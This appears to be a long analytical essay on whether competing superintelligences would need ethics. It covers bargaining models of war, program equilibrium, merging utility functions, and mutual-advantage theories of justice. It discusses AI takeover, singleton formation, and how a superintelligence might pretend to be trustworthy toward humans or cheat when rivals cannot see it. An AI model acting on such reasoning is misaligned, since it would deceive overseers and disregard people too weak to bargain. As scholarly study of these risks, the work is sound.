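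Shifting power is a more common motive. Suppose the hardware yields 100 a year for ten years, and the winner of a war takes all the yield from then on. A war now is worth 0.5 × 1,000 − 20 = 480 to each side, while an even split would give each 500. But A will finish a better chip next year, which will raise its chance of winning to 90 per cent. War will then be worth only 0.1 × 900 − 20 = 70 to B, so A will be able to give B only that much. Even if A gives B all of the first year's yield, B can expect at most 170 from peace. B attacks now because war is worth 480 to it.

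A would gladly promise to keep sharing equally to avoid a war, but both know that A will have no reason to keep the promise once it has the chip. B may therefore fight now even if it never expects A to attack, because, as Fearon points out, a declining power fights to avoid the peace it would have to accept later.

Some deals change the balance of power between the parties. In 1939 Finland refused to give the Soviet Union a few small islands, partly because it thought Stalin would use them to press for more, and the two went to war. Among AIs, giving up a chip factory could shift power in the same way. Goldstein's example for conflicts between AIs and humans is the right to self-improvement, since even a limited right would give an AI some additional power.

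**Indivisible stakes.** Fearon accepted that disputes over something indivisible, such as the throne of Spain, could in theory cause a war, but noted that the parties can usually pay compensation, take turns or draw lots. Mafia bosses have reportedly used lotteries to share out building contracts. Superintelligences could divide energy, matter and computing time quite finely, though the position of sole ruler is harder to divide. They could draw lots for it, but the losers would have to stand by while the winner became too strong to resist, so the underlying problem would be commitment.

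If the AIs like to gamble, there can also be no deal that both prefer to war. Suppose each AI values a share of *x* at *x*²/100, so half the hardware is worth only a quarter as much as all of it. War is still worth 30 to each, but each now needs a share of about 55 to do as well from a deal, and those shares add up to more than 100. Fearon thought that few human leaders had such preferences, with Hitler as a possible exception. If intelligence is compatible with any goal, a superintelligence could have them.

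### What greater intelligence would change

Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni (2022), in *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, ask why capable AIs would ever fight a war that leaves all of them worse off than some available alternative. One possible answer they consider is that AIs may be capable enough to wage such a war but not capable enough to avoid it. This seems plausible, because intelligence helps with some of the causes above much more than others.

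| Cause of war | Likely effect of greater intelligence |
|---|---|
| Mistakes about the odds | Removes most of them |
| Secrets and bluffing | Improves both lying and lie detection |
| First-strike advantage | Could go either way, depending on the weapons and defences it produces |
| Shifting power | Makes it worse if one side can pull ahead quickly |
| Indivisible stakes | Helps, by finding more ways to pay compensation |
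| Appetite for gambling | None, since this is part of the agent's goals |

The first two rows are easy to confuse. Fearon relies on a standard game theory argument that two fully rational agents with the same information should reach the same estimate of the odds. Generals who study the same facts and still disagree are making mistakes, and superintelligences should make fewer. But if each superintelligence has a secret weapon, they have different information, however well they reason.

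Goldstein expects humans and AIs to misjudge each other badly, since a war between them would have no precedent and AI abilities are hard to measure. Some of his reasons would matter less among AIs, because they would make decisions at similar speeds and those with similar designs might analyse evidence in similar ways. But a first war between superintelligences would also have no precedent, and its weapons might be entirely new.

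Superintelligences might also be able to prove what they know and bind themselves to their promises, perhaps by opening their code to inspection. In the introduction to *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?*, a Center on Long-Term Risk series, Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni accept that this could prevent some conflicts but see two obstacles. Basic limits of computation may restrict proof and commitment, and adopting the necessary technology may be too risky while several AIs are still gaining power. For example, a superintelligence that reveals its defences to make peace also shows its rivals where to attack. They add that agents could still fight because they failed to coordinate or because their goals favoured conflict.

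Shifting power is the cause that greater intelligence seems most likely to make worse. Goldstein gives three reasons to expect AI power to change quickly: more data and computing power make AIs more capable, new abilities can appear suddenly, and AIs may come to improve themselves. He applies these to humans, who would fall behind. Among superintelligences, only a change in relative strength matters, so ten that improve at the same pace give one another no reason to attack. If one makes a breakthrough, the other nine face B's problem with the chip, and they may have days instead of a year to respond. Rivals can often adjust to a gradual change by bargaining, but a sudden change gives them less chance to do so.

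The rising side can avoid an attack by sharing its gains. Fearon notes that in classical European diplomacy, a state that gained territory sometimes let its rivals gain some too so that they wouldn't attack it. A superintelligence could give its rivals some of its hardware, or even its breakthrough, which could be copied with almost no resources. But it would have to do this before they attacked, and they would have to believe it wasn't holding back something better.

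### Choosing among the equilibria

Even rivals that could trust each other might fail to settle on the same rule. Goldstein illustrates this with a choice between limited and total war.

| | Other side limits the war | Other side wages total war |
|---|---|---|
| **You limit the war** | 0.4 | 0 |
| **You wage total war** | 0.3 | 0.1 |

Limiting the war is the best choice if the other side does the same, and the worst if it does not. With these numbers, it is worth doing only if you think the other side is at least 50% likely to hold back. Humans have often relied on focal points, which are limits that stand out so clearly that each side expects the other to notice them, such as a coastline or the line between nuclear and conventional weapons. Goldstein suspects that AIs and humans would have few of these in common, since an AI may have no cities or civilians. Superintelligences would have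 more in common with one another. For example, they might all depend on data centres, so a rule against attacking data centres would protect them all.

Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026) center their argument on such choices in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*. They define cooperation as the negotiation process by which a society reaches good equilibria and avoids bad ones. By this definition, an AI cannot be cooperative by itself, though it can be good at chess by itself. Even competition can count as part of cooperation if it leads the group to a better equilibrium.

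A "solipsistic" AI is one whose designers treated the world, including other agents, as a fixed source of data. Such an AI may fail when those agents react to it. In one scenario, rival booking systems make phantom restaurant reservations to secure tables for their users, and the restaurants' systems overbook in response. Although each system does its own job perfectly, the evening ends with empty tables and hundreds of people who could not get one.

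They call this kind of optimisation "self-undermining". Formally, a policy has the property if the change that would most improve its performance on past data makes its performance in use worse:

∇*J*<sub>train</sub> · ∇*J*<sub>deploy</sub> < 0

Suppose A learns from old records when B's satellites are out of range and moves forbidden parts at those times. The more A does this, the sooner B changes the orbits. If a little more smuggling would gain A 2 points with the orbits unchanged, but B's reaction loses A 3 points, A ends up 1 point worse off.

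The paper's one formal result, for which Trivedi and colleagues sketch a proof, gives conditions under which this happens. The policy must benefit its owner if the other agents don't react. The others must respond as well as they can, in ways that change smoothly with the policy, and their responses must harm the owner by more than the policy's initial benefit. The conclusion follows almost immediately from these conditions. The result doesn't establish how often real situations meet them, and it doesn't apply where the reaction helps, as when a supplier meets new demand by building another factory.

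The claim that greater capability will not solve the problem rests on arguments rather than a proof. A powerful new system creates situations that no past data describe. Other agents react to its predictions, much as traders react to a forecast and so make it wrong. If A models B, and B models A's model of B, the modelling has no natural end, so A has to stop somewhere and treat B as fixed.

These are good reasons to doubt that a superintelligence could predict its rivals perfectly, but it may not need to. In the repeated game, A only has to know that B will notice a breach and respond, and an AI that sees its exploitation of others backfire has a selfish reason to stop. Trivedi and colleagues also criticise a way of building AI, not intelligence itself. They set aside definitions based on how capable a system is, so their thesis does not cover a superintelligence that learned among rivals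 that adapted to it.

They reply to a second objection, that competition will weed out uncooperative AIs. They argue that competition favours cooperation when agents meet the same identifiable partners repeatedly, can punish cheats and have time to learn before the damage builds up. Today's AI agents often deal with strangers through intermediaries, and their owners can retrain them or hide behind shell companies. A handful of long-lived superintelligences might meet the first two conditions better than these agents do. The third is harder to meet when a single mistake can destroy the whole society before it learns anything.

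Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020) were more hopeful about capability in an earlier research agenda, *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*. They divided cooperation into abilities that researchers could build and measure, such as understanding other agents, communicating with them and making credible commitments, along with institutions to support those abilities. In the bargaining model, these would let rivals find more deals and keep them, but would not determine which deal they chose. Dafoe and colleagues also warned that agents can use cooperative skills to exclude others, and that some of these skills are similar to those used for coercion. Two superintelligences that could communicate perfectly and bind themselves to their promises could agree to ban a weapon, or to attack a third and divide what it owned.

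## Whether they would need ethics or could use contracts, inspection or merger

Two companies that distrust each other can still work together by signing a contract, auditing each other's books or merging, even if neither is virtuous. Superintelligences might have far better versions of these tools. With contracts and inspection, they would still have norms, because a breach would have consequences, but none of them would have to value those norms for their own sake. If they merged completely, there would be no rivals left to need norms.

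### Contracts

A contract deters cheating the way a sanction does, except that the fine goes to the victim. Suppose A and B agree that if only one of them breaks the weapons ban, it gives the other 3 points. Each then does best by keeping the ban, whatever the other does, even if it doesn't care about the other at all.

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested such arrangements on six AI agents built on language models, each told to maximise its own points in four games that resemble the prisoner's dilemma. On a scale from 0 (everyone defects) to 1 (everyone cooperates), the agents averaged 0.07 in the plain games, 0.80 when they could vote on binding payments, and 0.70 when they could hand their decision to a mediator whose plan everyone knew. They averaged 0.59 when they played the same partner repeatedly, and at most 0.32 when they could see records of how strangers had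 behaved. The agents mostly justified their choices by their own payoffs, so ethics had little to do with the improvement.

But the software that ran the games also collected the payments. Superintelligences with no ruler above them have no such software, and a victim destroyed by a first strike cannot collect. They could leave deposits with a third party, but it would have to be strong enough to stop either side from seizing them and honest enough not to take them itself.

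### Reading each other's code

Computer programs can make promises that people cannot, because another program can read them. Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, imagined a game in which each player submits a program instead of a move. Each program can read the other's text before choosing. Suppose A and B both submit this one:

- If the other program is identical to this one, keep the ban. Otherwise, break it.

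The two programs' texts match, so both keep the ban and get 3. If A submits any other program, the texts differ, B's program breaks the ban, and A gets at most 1. Neither can gain by switching programs, so the pair is a "program equilibrium".

This works in a single round because B's program reacts to A's plan before A can carry it out. Repetition, by contrast, fails when one strike can remove the victim. Tennenholtz also proved that such programs can sustain the same wide range of outcomes that the folk theorem allows in repeated games, including very unequal ones.

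Demanding an exact copy is fragile, since one extra space in the text is enough to end the peace. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, compare a world of such programs to a war between incompatible cliques. They studied a more tolerant program called FairBot, which cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it. Two FairBots seem bound to get stuck, each waiting for a proof about the other, but a result in logic called Löb's theorem shows that they cooperate:

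1. Let P be the statement that both FairBots cooperate.
2. If a proof of P exists, each FairBot will find it and cooperate, so P will be true.
3. The FairBots' own system of arithmetic can prove step 2.
4. By Löb's theorem, a system that can prove "if P is provable, then P is true" can also prove P.
5. So a proof of P exists, and both FairBots find it and cooperate.

The two FairBots can be written in different programming languages. As long as their arithmetic proves only true statements, neither will cooperate with a program that defects against it. Real programs cannot search forever, but a FairBot that checks only proofs up to a certain length also cooperates with its copy if the limit is high enough. How high it must be is still an open problem, according to *Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026), a survey for mathematicians.

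Barasz and colleagues thought FairBot too generous, because it cooperates even with a program that always cooperates. They preferred PrudentBot, which also requires a proof that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects. PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot but exploits a program that always cooperates. If A and B worked this way, they would respect each other because each could retaliate, and both would take what they liked from anyone who could not.

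Programs can also simulate each other instead of proving things about each other. To avoid an endless loop of simulations, each program cooperates outright some of the time, say one time in ten, and otherwise copies what its simulated opponent does. The chain of simulations then ends after ten steps on average. Against such a program, one that always breaks the ban gets 5 one time in ten and 1 the rest of the time. That averages 1.4, less than the 3 it would get by cooperating.

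### What inspection can miss

Reading code is harder in practice. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) describes a 2013 tournament in which programs of any kind could read one another's code. Analysing the code worked so badly that the three best programs ignored it and moved at random. Language models have since become fairly good at the task. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) tested whether models could predict if each of 239 programs would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperated. The best model was right 88 per cent of the time, and 84 per cent when random strings replaced all the names in the code. Superintelligences would be much better at reading code, but the code would be written by other superintelligences and might be harder to analyse.

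The agents may not be readable code. Today's AIs are neural networks, billions of numbers adjusted by training, and Levine notes that even their engineers often cannot follow how they think. FairBot needs a proof about its opponent, and nobody knows how to prove that a large neural network will keep a promise. A superintelligence could get around this by putting its weapons factories under the control of a short program that its rivals can check. The language models in Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's experiments did something similar when they wrote readable programs to play for them. The rivals would still have to make sure that nothing else could operate the factories.

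An inspector only needs its rivals to choose programs that it can check, not a method that works on every possible program. *God Hates Singletons*, an essay in Palladium magazine, argues that the difficulty of inspection is fundamental, because results such as Gödel's and Löb's show that no consistent system can fully model its own consequences, but Löb's theorem is also the reason FairBot cooperates.

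The harder problems are physical. A can show B a peaceful program while running a different one. Even if B confirms that every machine at a site runs the right program, A may keep a copy of itself elsewhere that has made no commitment. Program equilibrium assumes that the program shown is the one that acts and that no other agent can act for the same owner.

### Merging into one

In *trade or merge?*, a post to an AI mailing list, Dai (2008) argued that AIs would often do better to merge than to trade. Companies that trade have to bargain, enforce contracts and cope with each other's secrets. Merging removes some of these problems but adds others, because managers and staff have aims of their own. Two AIs could avoid the added problems by building a third AI that maximises a weighted average of their utility functions and giving it everything they own. They would have to check the new AI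 only once, while building it, and Dai thought this would be much easier than finding out what program an existing AI is running. Any society of AIs might therefore merge voluntarily into a singleton.

Weights alone cannot produce every compromise. Suppose that A's goal is to make paperclips, B's is to make staples, and a ton of steel makes a ton of either. A merged AI that maximises 0.51 × clips + 0.49 × staples will make only clips, because each ton of steel then scores slightly more. With equal weights, every division of the steel scores the same. No weights would make the AI aim for a 60–40 split, so A and B would have to write the split into its goal in some other way.

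*Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) proved that fixed weights also waste opportunities if the parties disagree about the facts. In its example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake between them. Each values half the cake at 20 and the whole at 30. Alice is 90 per cent sure that the robot's camera will give the cake a red tint, and Bob is 90 per cent sure that the tint will be green. If the robot always halves the cake, each gets 20. If it gives Alice the whole cake when the tint is red and Bob the whole cake when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. Both prefer this bet, but no robot with fixed weights can carry it out.

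In general, if no other plan is better for both parties, the machine must choose the action that maximises

*w*<sub>1</sub>*P*<sub>1</sub>*E*<sub>1</sub> + *w*<sub>2</sub>*P*<sub>2</sub>*E*<sub>2</sub>

Here *w* is a party's starting weight, *P* is the probability, under that party's beliefs, of everything the machine has observed so far, and *E* is the value the party would expect from the action. If Alice and Bob start with equal weights and the tint is red, Alice's interests count nine times as much as Bob's from then on. After three such observations, they would count 729 times as much. A superintelligence could therefore join a merger as an equal partner, on terms it thought favourable, and soon have almost no influence. Parties with the same beliefs avoid this because their relative weights never change, and superintelligences that shared their information would probably disagree less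 than people do.

A machine that serves only Alice also satisfies Critch's condition, since any change in Bob's favour would make her worse off. The parties would still have to bargain, and Critch did not claim to have solved that problem. Each party also has a reason to exaggerate how well it would do alone, and the same problem of private information can lead rivals to war. Averaging goals also requires goals that someone can write down and average, which a mind with many shifting aims may not have.

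If these problems can be solved, the case for norms is much weaker. The economist Robin Hanson has suggested that humans could live comfortably among far more capable robots if the robots kept the peace among themselves with the same laws that protected our property. In a later post, *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost*, Dai replies that AIs able to merge would have no reason to use laws among themselves.

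### Calculating when to cheat

AIs might also do without ethics by reasoning well. Millidge (2025) raised this possibility in a keynote to the Post-AGI Workshop in San Diego that was mostly hopeful about a world of many AIs. He pointed out that plankton have competed fiercely for ages without one species taking over, in answer to the common fear that fierce competition would strip AIs of every value except survival and growth. When one species becomes common, others gain by specialising against it, much as weaker states band together against a strong one.

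He argued that human values came from the same kind of competition. Groups that cooperated beat individuals who did not, so affection and friendship spread. Anger and envy led people to punish cheats and stop anyone from becoming too powerful, and cultures later turned these drives into ideas such as justice and honour. A society of AIs might develop similar values, but only under six conditions.

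| Condition | Why cooperative values need it | What could change among AIs |
|---|---|---|
| Roughly equal power | A coalition can restrain any one member | One AI may become stronger than all the others together |
| Gains from trade | Cooperation has to be worth something | Immortal AIs with one fixed goal each may have little to offer one another |
| Cheating is possible | Many values exist to prevent it | AIs that read one another's minds may have no cheats to guard against |
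| Memory and reputation | Cheats have to face their victims again | Memories should be better, but merging blurs who did what |
| Communication | Large groups have to negotiate | AIs could transmit whole states of mind |
| Limited computation | Agents need simple rules | AIs may be able to work out every case afresh |

Some of these changes would make cooperation easier and ethics less necessary. For example, if AIs could read one another's thoughts, they might cooperate far more than humans do and not need honesty as a virtue. Millidge also pointed out that a coalition can still restrain an AI that is stronger than any other single AI but weaker than all of them combined.

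The last condition matters most for the argument about ethics. Millidge regards rules such as "thou shalt not steal" as shortcuts. Stealing usually turns out badly for the thief, so people who cannot tell the exceptions in advance do better if they never steal. An agent that could identify the exceptions would not need the rule. It would keep calculating the best moment to defect, though Millidge allows that it might always conclude it should never do so.

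The more harm a mistake would do, the more accurate the calculation has to be. Suppose A gains 5 points if it cheats unnoticed and loses 10 if it is caught. It should cheat only when it is more than two-thirds sure of getting away with it. If discovery would start a war that loses A 1,000 points, it has to be more than 99.5 per cent sure. Rivals as clever as A will be hiding their detectors, so A may rarely be that sure. A superintelligence might therefore keep a simple rule against doomsday weapons long after it had dropped its rules about small thefts. But the rule would still fail if A knew that its rivals could not see what it was doing, for example because a solar storm had blinded their satellites for a month.

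Commenters on the published talk thought Millidge had confused an internalised ethic with a habit that serves as a shortcut. People value a friend for the friend's own sake, but they keep most habits only because the habits work. One commenter had used the same kind of appointment calendar for five years and dropped it as soon as somebody suggested a better one. On this view, an AI that cooperates out of habit would also betray its allies once it found a better option, only a little later than an AI that recalculates every time.

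Others doubted that AIs would develop human-like values even if they had to cooperate. Evolution could have given a social, tool-using animal instincts as different from ours as a crab's leg is from a mouse's. AIs could also work out when to be curious or friendly without having a drive to be either. Several commenters denied that competition reliably produces goodness. Someone conceded this in a reply, claiming only that competition can produce goodness and that it did so in human evolution.

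### Why internalised ethics might still pay

Inspection takes a lot of resources if every superintelligence has to watch every other all the time. If one of them really does not want forbidden weapons, the others can safely watch it less, and it can keep more of its defences secret.

Contracts also have gaps. A and B can ban every weapon they know of, but a superintelligence may later invent one that the contract doesn't cover. The contract would then allow an agent to build it, but an agent that has adopted the ban's purpose, which is that nobody should be able to destroy everyone, will hold back even before the contract is amended.

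Others also offer better terms to an agent they can trust. Glass's tournament gives a rough idea of how much this can be worth. Each player wrote its strategy in plain language, and a language model decided whether that strategy would share 60 units with another player or keep them all. A share was worth about five times as much to the recipient as to the giver, so a player gained much by making its willingness to cooperate easy to read. Strategies that shared with cooperators and took from exploiters did best, while the player that shared with everyone came second to last. Internalised ethics can therefore benefit an agent without being unconditional.

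All three advantages depend on others being able to tell that the ethics is real, since a liar would make the same promises. Rivals would therefore still need inspection, though ethics might change what they inspect. Dai suggested that minds able to rewrite themselves could all adopt one combined utility function, perhaps with a trusted third party to check the change. A and B could make a smaller change, with each adding one value to its own goals, a strong aversion to weapons that could kill everyone. They would have to verify the change, but afterwards neither would want to undo it, and the ban would hold even in a solar storm.

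A purely selfish agent would have a reason to accept this exchange, so it is the strongest case for expecting superintelligences to internalise ethics. The exchange has the same physical weakness as other forms of inspection, because B must be sure that A has altered every copy of itself. It also produces only the values that the parties bargained for, so A could sincerely abhor weapons that threaten B and still not care about the people in a town downwind of its fuel tests.

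### Whether there would still be several

The argument that rivalry would lead superintelligences to ethics assumes there will be rivals, and there may never be any. *The polarity problem* suggests that one AI will probably dominate if the first to seek power gains it quickly compared with the delay before the second arrives. If rivals do exist, they could merge. Dai thought that mergers by self-modification might stop when two large groups remained, because no trusted third party would be left.

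Palladium argues the opposite, that no singleton could last. Any mind or state large enough to rule the world needs specialised parts, the parts develop conflicting interests, and without an outside enemy nothing forces them to stay together. This describes empires fairly well, but the evidence comes from human minds and institutions, which cannot verify or rewrite their parts as AIs might. Millidge similarly argues that a pharaoh could not conquer the world partly because any general he sent out might want to be pharaoh, whereas an AI could send a copy of itself and stay in constant contact.

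Distance would limit contact, however, because signals would take minutes to cross a mind built around a star and years to reach the nearest other star. A distant copy would have to act alone and might come to want different things, a divergence Millidge compares to cancer. He also imagines minds that behave like slime moulds, whose cells join up for some purposes and then separate. Still, he suspects that a singleton is the eventual outcome, since a world can enter that state more easily than it can leave. Bostrom noted that surveillance and reliable lie detection would help a singleton to form, while strong cryptography would make some kinds of singleton harder to maintain.

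A shared ethics might also create a singleton. Bostrom describes a moral code that requires its followers to favour one another. Once enough agents have joined and can detect breaches, outsiders gain by joining too, so the code spreads until it applies everywhere. If it prescribes enough to coordinate the whole society towards common goals, Bostrom counts it as a singleton, even though no single member rules.

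The seven-step argument starts from a world without a singleton, but if the norms in step 6 work well enough, they create one. The steps are still consistent, because step 1 can describe the starting point and step 6 the outcome. The argument then becomes an account of how rivals might create a singleton by consent.

Whether a shared code amounts to a singleton depends largely on how much it governs. A code that bans one weapon and leaves everything else to its members does not direct society towards common goals, so it need not be a singleton. But Bostrom also allows for a singleton that only guarantees security in the background. A ban on weapons that could kill everyone comes close to this, because it can never be allowed to fail. Its members would have to search any site where such a weapon might be being built and overpower anyone who refused them entry. They could keep different goals,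 such as making paperclips or staples, but none of them could opt out of the ban.

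## Who is protected by rules made for mutual advantage

A ban on weapons that could kill everyone would protect bystanders as well as the superintelligences that agreed to it. Other rules might not, since two AIs could agree to leave each other's data centres alone and still take people's farms. Philosophers have argued about this problem for centuries because many of them explain justice by mutual advantage, the principle that rules bind only parties who each gain from accepting them. This principle gives even a selfish person a reason to be just, but it seems to give no protection to anyone too weak to help or harm the others.

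### Equal power to kill

In *Leviathan* (1651), the English philosopher Thomas Hobbes started from the claim that nobody is strong enough to be safe, because the weakest person can kill the strongest by plotting in secret or by joining with others in the same danger. Each person can therefore hope to take what another has, and knows that others hope the same. The safest course is to strike first and gain power over as many people as possible, so even those who would rather live quietly end up fighting.

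Everyone has a reason to leave this condition. People leave it by giving up the right to do whatever they like and keeping only as much liberty against others as they would allow others against themselves. Hobbes thought people should give up this right only if others do too, because anyone who gives it up while others keep it becomes their prey. He also thought people keep promises only because they fear the consequences of breaking them. In his account, kings have no power above them, so they stay ready for war with one another, with forts, guns and spies on their frontiers. Superintelligences with no ruler would resemble these kings more than their subjects.

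A party that nobody else could kill would have no such reason to give up anything. David Hume imagined this case in *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), in a passage that *Hume's theory of justice and Vanderschraaf's Vulnerability Objection* (Sugden, 2019) examines. He supposed that rational creatures lived among us but were so weak in body and mind that they could never "make us feel the effects of their resentment". He concluded that we would have to treat them gently out of humanity, but that justice would not restrain us and they could have no property rights against us. According to *Hume on Resentment* (1980), Hume's earlier *Treatise* had listed only moderate scarcity and moderate selfishness as the conditions for justice, and the *Enquiry* added a rough equality of power.

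Hume saw that the strong may wrongly think others are too weak to be owed justice. He wrote that Europeans in America had been tempted to see the native peoples this way, and had thrown off the restraints of justice "and even of humanity". The duty of humanity, which was supposed to protect the weak, did not protect the native peoples.

Sugden argues that Hume did not regard duties of humanity as weaker than duties of justice. A father's duty to care for his children is as strict as a debtor's duty to repay a loan, and British law in Hume's time required every parish to support its destitute. The two differ in where the feeling of obligation comes from. Humanity comes directly from sympathy, while justice begins with rules that serve everyone's interests and that people later come to approve of. But Hume was describing human psychology. A superintelligence without sympathy would still have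 the selfish reason Hume gives for dealing justly with its equals, but no reason to be gentle with the weak.

### Gauthier's constrained maximisers

The philosopher David Gauthier tried to derive morality from rational choice alone, without relying on sympathy. *The Incompleat Egoist* (Gauthier 1983) argues that egoism works when a person's surroundings are fixed, as in a perfect market where every buyer takes prices as given. But when each person's best choice depends on what the others choose, egoists fall further short of their own goals than some non-egoists do, as happens to A and B when both build the banned weapon.

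His solution, which he set out fully in *Morals by Agreement* (1986), is to become a "constrained maximiser". Unlike a straightforward maximiser, which always picks whatever benefits it most at the time, a constrained maximiser keeps its part of a joint plan even when it would gain by cheating. It does this only if the plan is fair, benefits it, and has enough support from the others for it to come out ahead. It does not cooperate with agents that it thinks will cheat.

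This disposition pays only if others can recognise it. Koons (1994) explains that Gauthier requires agents to be at least "translucent", so that each has a reasonably good chance of identifying how another makes decisions. The payoffs of the weapons game show how good that chance must be. Imagine a population made up equally of constrained and straightforward agents, who meet in random pairs and play once. Constrained agents always recognise one another, but they mistake a straightforward agent for one of their own with probability *q*. The average payoffs are:

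- constrained: 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × (1 − *q*) = 2 − 0.5*q*
- straightforward: 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (1 + 4*q*) = 1 + 2*q*

Constrained agents do better if *q* is below 0.4, so they can misread a cheat more than a third of the time and still benefit. Superintelligences that could inspect one another's code might make this mistake much less often.

A constrained maximiser has internalised its agreements, so it would keep the weapons ban even when nobody could check. Some philosophers doubt that this would be rational, because a disposition can be worth having without being worth acting on. For example, an AI might benefit from being disposed to carry out its threats whatever the consequences, but if it threatened to blow up the planet and somebody defied it, carrying out the threat would still be foolish.

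Even if Gauthier is right, A owes nothing to the town downwind of its fuel tests, because the townspeople have nothing to offer it in a joint plan. Gauthier accepted this consequence, writing in a passage quoted by Sugden that animals, the unborn and people with severe disabilities from birth fall "beyond the pale of a morality tied to mutuality". Humans may also be less able to read a superintelligence than its rivals are, so it could profit by pretending to be constrained when it deals with them.

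In *A Theory of Justice*, John Rawls avoided this result by having the parties choose the rules behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing who they will be. Each then has a reason to protect the weak in case he turns out to be one of them. Gauthier points out that nobody behind the veil has anything to bargain with, so the agreement is one person's decision under uncertainty. The bargainers in Gauthier's own theory know their circumstances and abilities. A superintelligence would also know that it was not a human, and it would agree to reason as if it might be one only if it already had some concern for fairness.

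### Can the contract include the weak?

The main complaint against theories of justice as mutual advantage is that they would deny the most vulnerable people any of the protections of justice. Vanderschraaf (2011) calls this the Vulnerability Objection in *Justice as mutual advantage and the vulnerable*.

The philosopher Allen Buchanan, quoted in Schmidtz's *The Limits of Reciprocity* (2012), objected that if justice is only reciprocity among contributors, we cannot use it to judge the choice of the basic framework for cooperation, even though that choice determines who can contribute. *Sharing with the vulnerable?* (Eriksson 2022) gives the example of someone who cannot walk, who is disabled in a society full of stairs but not in one full of ramps. On a mutual-advantage view, people who can climb stairs have a reason to build ramps only if they gain more from the extra workers than they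 spend on construction. Similarly, superintelligences might build an economy in which every deal closes within a microsecond. Humans could not contribute to it, and a theory based on reciprocity would give them no grounds to object to the design.

One reply is that mutual advantage need not explain all of morality. Schmidtz places reciprocity at the core of a just society but holds that any one principle is only part of justice. Hume likewise allowed a role for humane concern. This reply works for people, who have other motives, but it gives purely selfish agents no new reason to protect anyone.

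Others reply that the weak contribute more than we notice. They may increase general trust, give love and care to those who support them, or obey the law. Eriksson answers that these contributions protect people only when others gain more from them than they give up in providing support. Someone who could do little damage by breaking the law cannot ask for much in return for keeping it. A person whose survival depends on making someone else feel loved is in a poor position to resist abuse.

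Vanderschraaf took a more ambitious approach in a later book, *Strategic Justice*. In his game, as Eriksson describes it, members of a community meet in changing pairs over many rounds. One member of each pair, the provider, has a good to divide with the other, the recipient. An active recipient can accept the offer or destroy the good, but an inactive one can do nothing. Chance assigns the roles, so everyone is sometimes inactive.

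The proposed rule is to offer half to anyone innocent and nothing to anyone guilty. A person becomes guilty by offering an innocent partner less than half, and active recipients then reject that person's offers. Under this rule, no provider gains by cheating an inactive partner, and everyone does better than if providers shared only with active recipients. Even a provider who meets only inactive recipients benefits, if that provider is also inactive more than about 29 per cent of the time. Vanderschraaf concluded that self-interested people could follow a rule that protects those who are inactive all their lives.

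Eriksson objects that the contributors would do better still under a rule that excluded only the permanently inactive. A simpler game shows why. Sugden models the collections that some British working-class communities held for sick workmates before the welfare state, then adds members who can fall ill but can never pay in. Suppose there are ten contributors and two such members, and each week one of the twelve falls ill at random. Every healthy contributor gives 1 unit, which is worth 3 to the person who is ill.

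| Rule | Average weekly gain for each contributor |
|---|---|
| No collections | 0 |
| Collections for all twelve | 1.33 |
| Collections for the ten contributors only | 1.50 |

The inclusive rule can last once it exists. If a contributor loses his own right to help by refusing to help a member who can never contribute, refusing is a bad bargain. He saves 1 unit but has a one in twelve chance of falling ill the next week and losing 27, an average loss of 2.25. However, if the ten contributors could choose the rule together and cared only about themselves, they would choose the third rule.

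*Three vulnerability objections to justice as mutual advantage* distinguishes the objection that rules made for mutual advantage cannot protect the vulnerable from the objection that they are not guaranteed to. Vanderschraaf's game answers the first objection but not the second. As under the folk theorem, something other than mutual advantage has to determine which rule is adopted.

Among humans, sympathy or habit may extend these rules to people who can't contribute. Sugden thinks people could easily move from "everyone who is not sick should contribute" to "everyone who is not sick should contribute if they can". Eriksson suggests that our ancestors may have evolved to share widely because telling the permanently weak from the temporarily ill took too much attention. A superintelligence could make that distinction with almost no effort, so neither explanation gives much reason to expect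 the same generosity from it.

### What a weak party could bargain for

The bargaining model of war, which leaves equals a wide range of possible deals, can also be used to calculate how much a weaker side can get. Suppose that 100 units of resources are at stake, and that the stronger side would win a war with probability 0.99 and lose 0.5 units in the fighting. Its expected payoff from war is then 0.99 × 100 − 0.5 = 98.5 units. It will accept any peace that leaves it at least that much, so it will give up at most 1.5 units to avoid fighting.

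The weaker side's 1 per cent chance of winning is worth 1 unit. If it would lose at least that much in the war, it has nothing to gain by fighting and would accept a peace that gave it nothing. Its share will therefore be between 0 and 1.5, and close to 0 if the stronger side can make a final offer and refuse to discuss it.

Three things would raise the upper limit:

| Change | Most that the stronger side would give up |
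|---|---|
| None | 1.5 |
| The weaker side's chance of winning rises to 10 per cent | 10.5 |
| The stronger side would lose 20 in a war | 21 |
| Peaceful cooperation would produce 10 extra units | 11.5 |

The second change does not require a real hope of victory. Finland lost its war with the Soviet Union in 1939–40, but according to the political scientist Sechser, its army destroyed thousands of Soviet aircraft and tanks and badly damaged the Red Army's prestige. However, the Soviets did not expect such fierce resistance, and harm that an attacker does not foresee cannot deter it. A weak party has to make its ability to do harm visible but not easy to remove.

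A third party could also make war less attractive by punishing the attacker, but it would need a reason to get involved. People disagree about whether shared property rights would give superintelligences a reason to protect humans.

None of these changes guarantees the weaker side a better deal. They raise only the upper limit on its share, unless it could expect to gain from a war. With a 10 per cent chance of winning and a loss of 4 in the fighting, for example, it would refuse any share below 6. If the stronger side keeps growing, its chance of winning will approach certainty and its losses will approach zero, so the upper limit will fall towards zero too.

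A small share might still be enough to live on. If the stake were all the sun's energy, 1.5 per cent would be vastly more than humanity uses now. The stronger side would have enough to be generous, but this calculation gives it no reason to be.

### Could superintelligences come to care anyway?

A superintelligence might also protect the weak out of impartial concern. Petersen (*Superintelligence as superethical*, 2016) thinks it could develop this concern by trying to work out what its own goal means.

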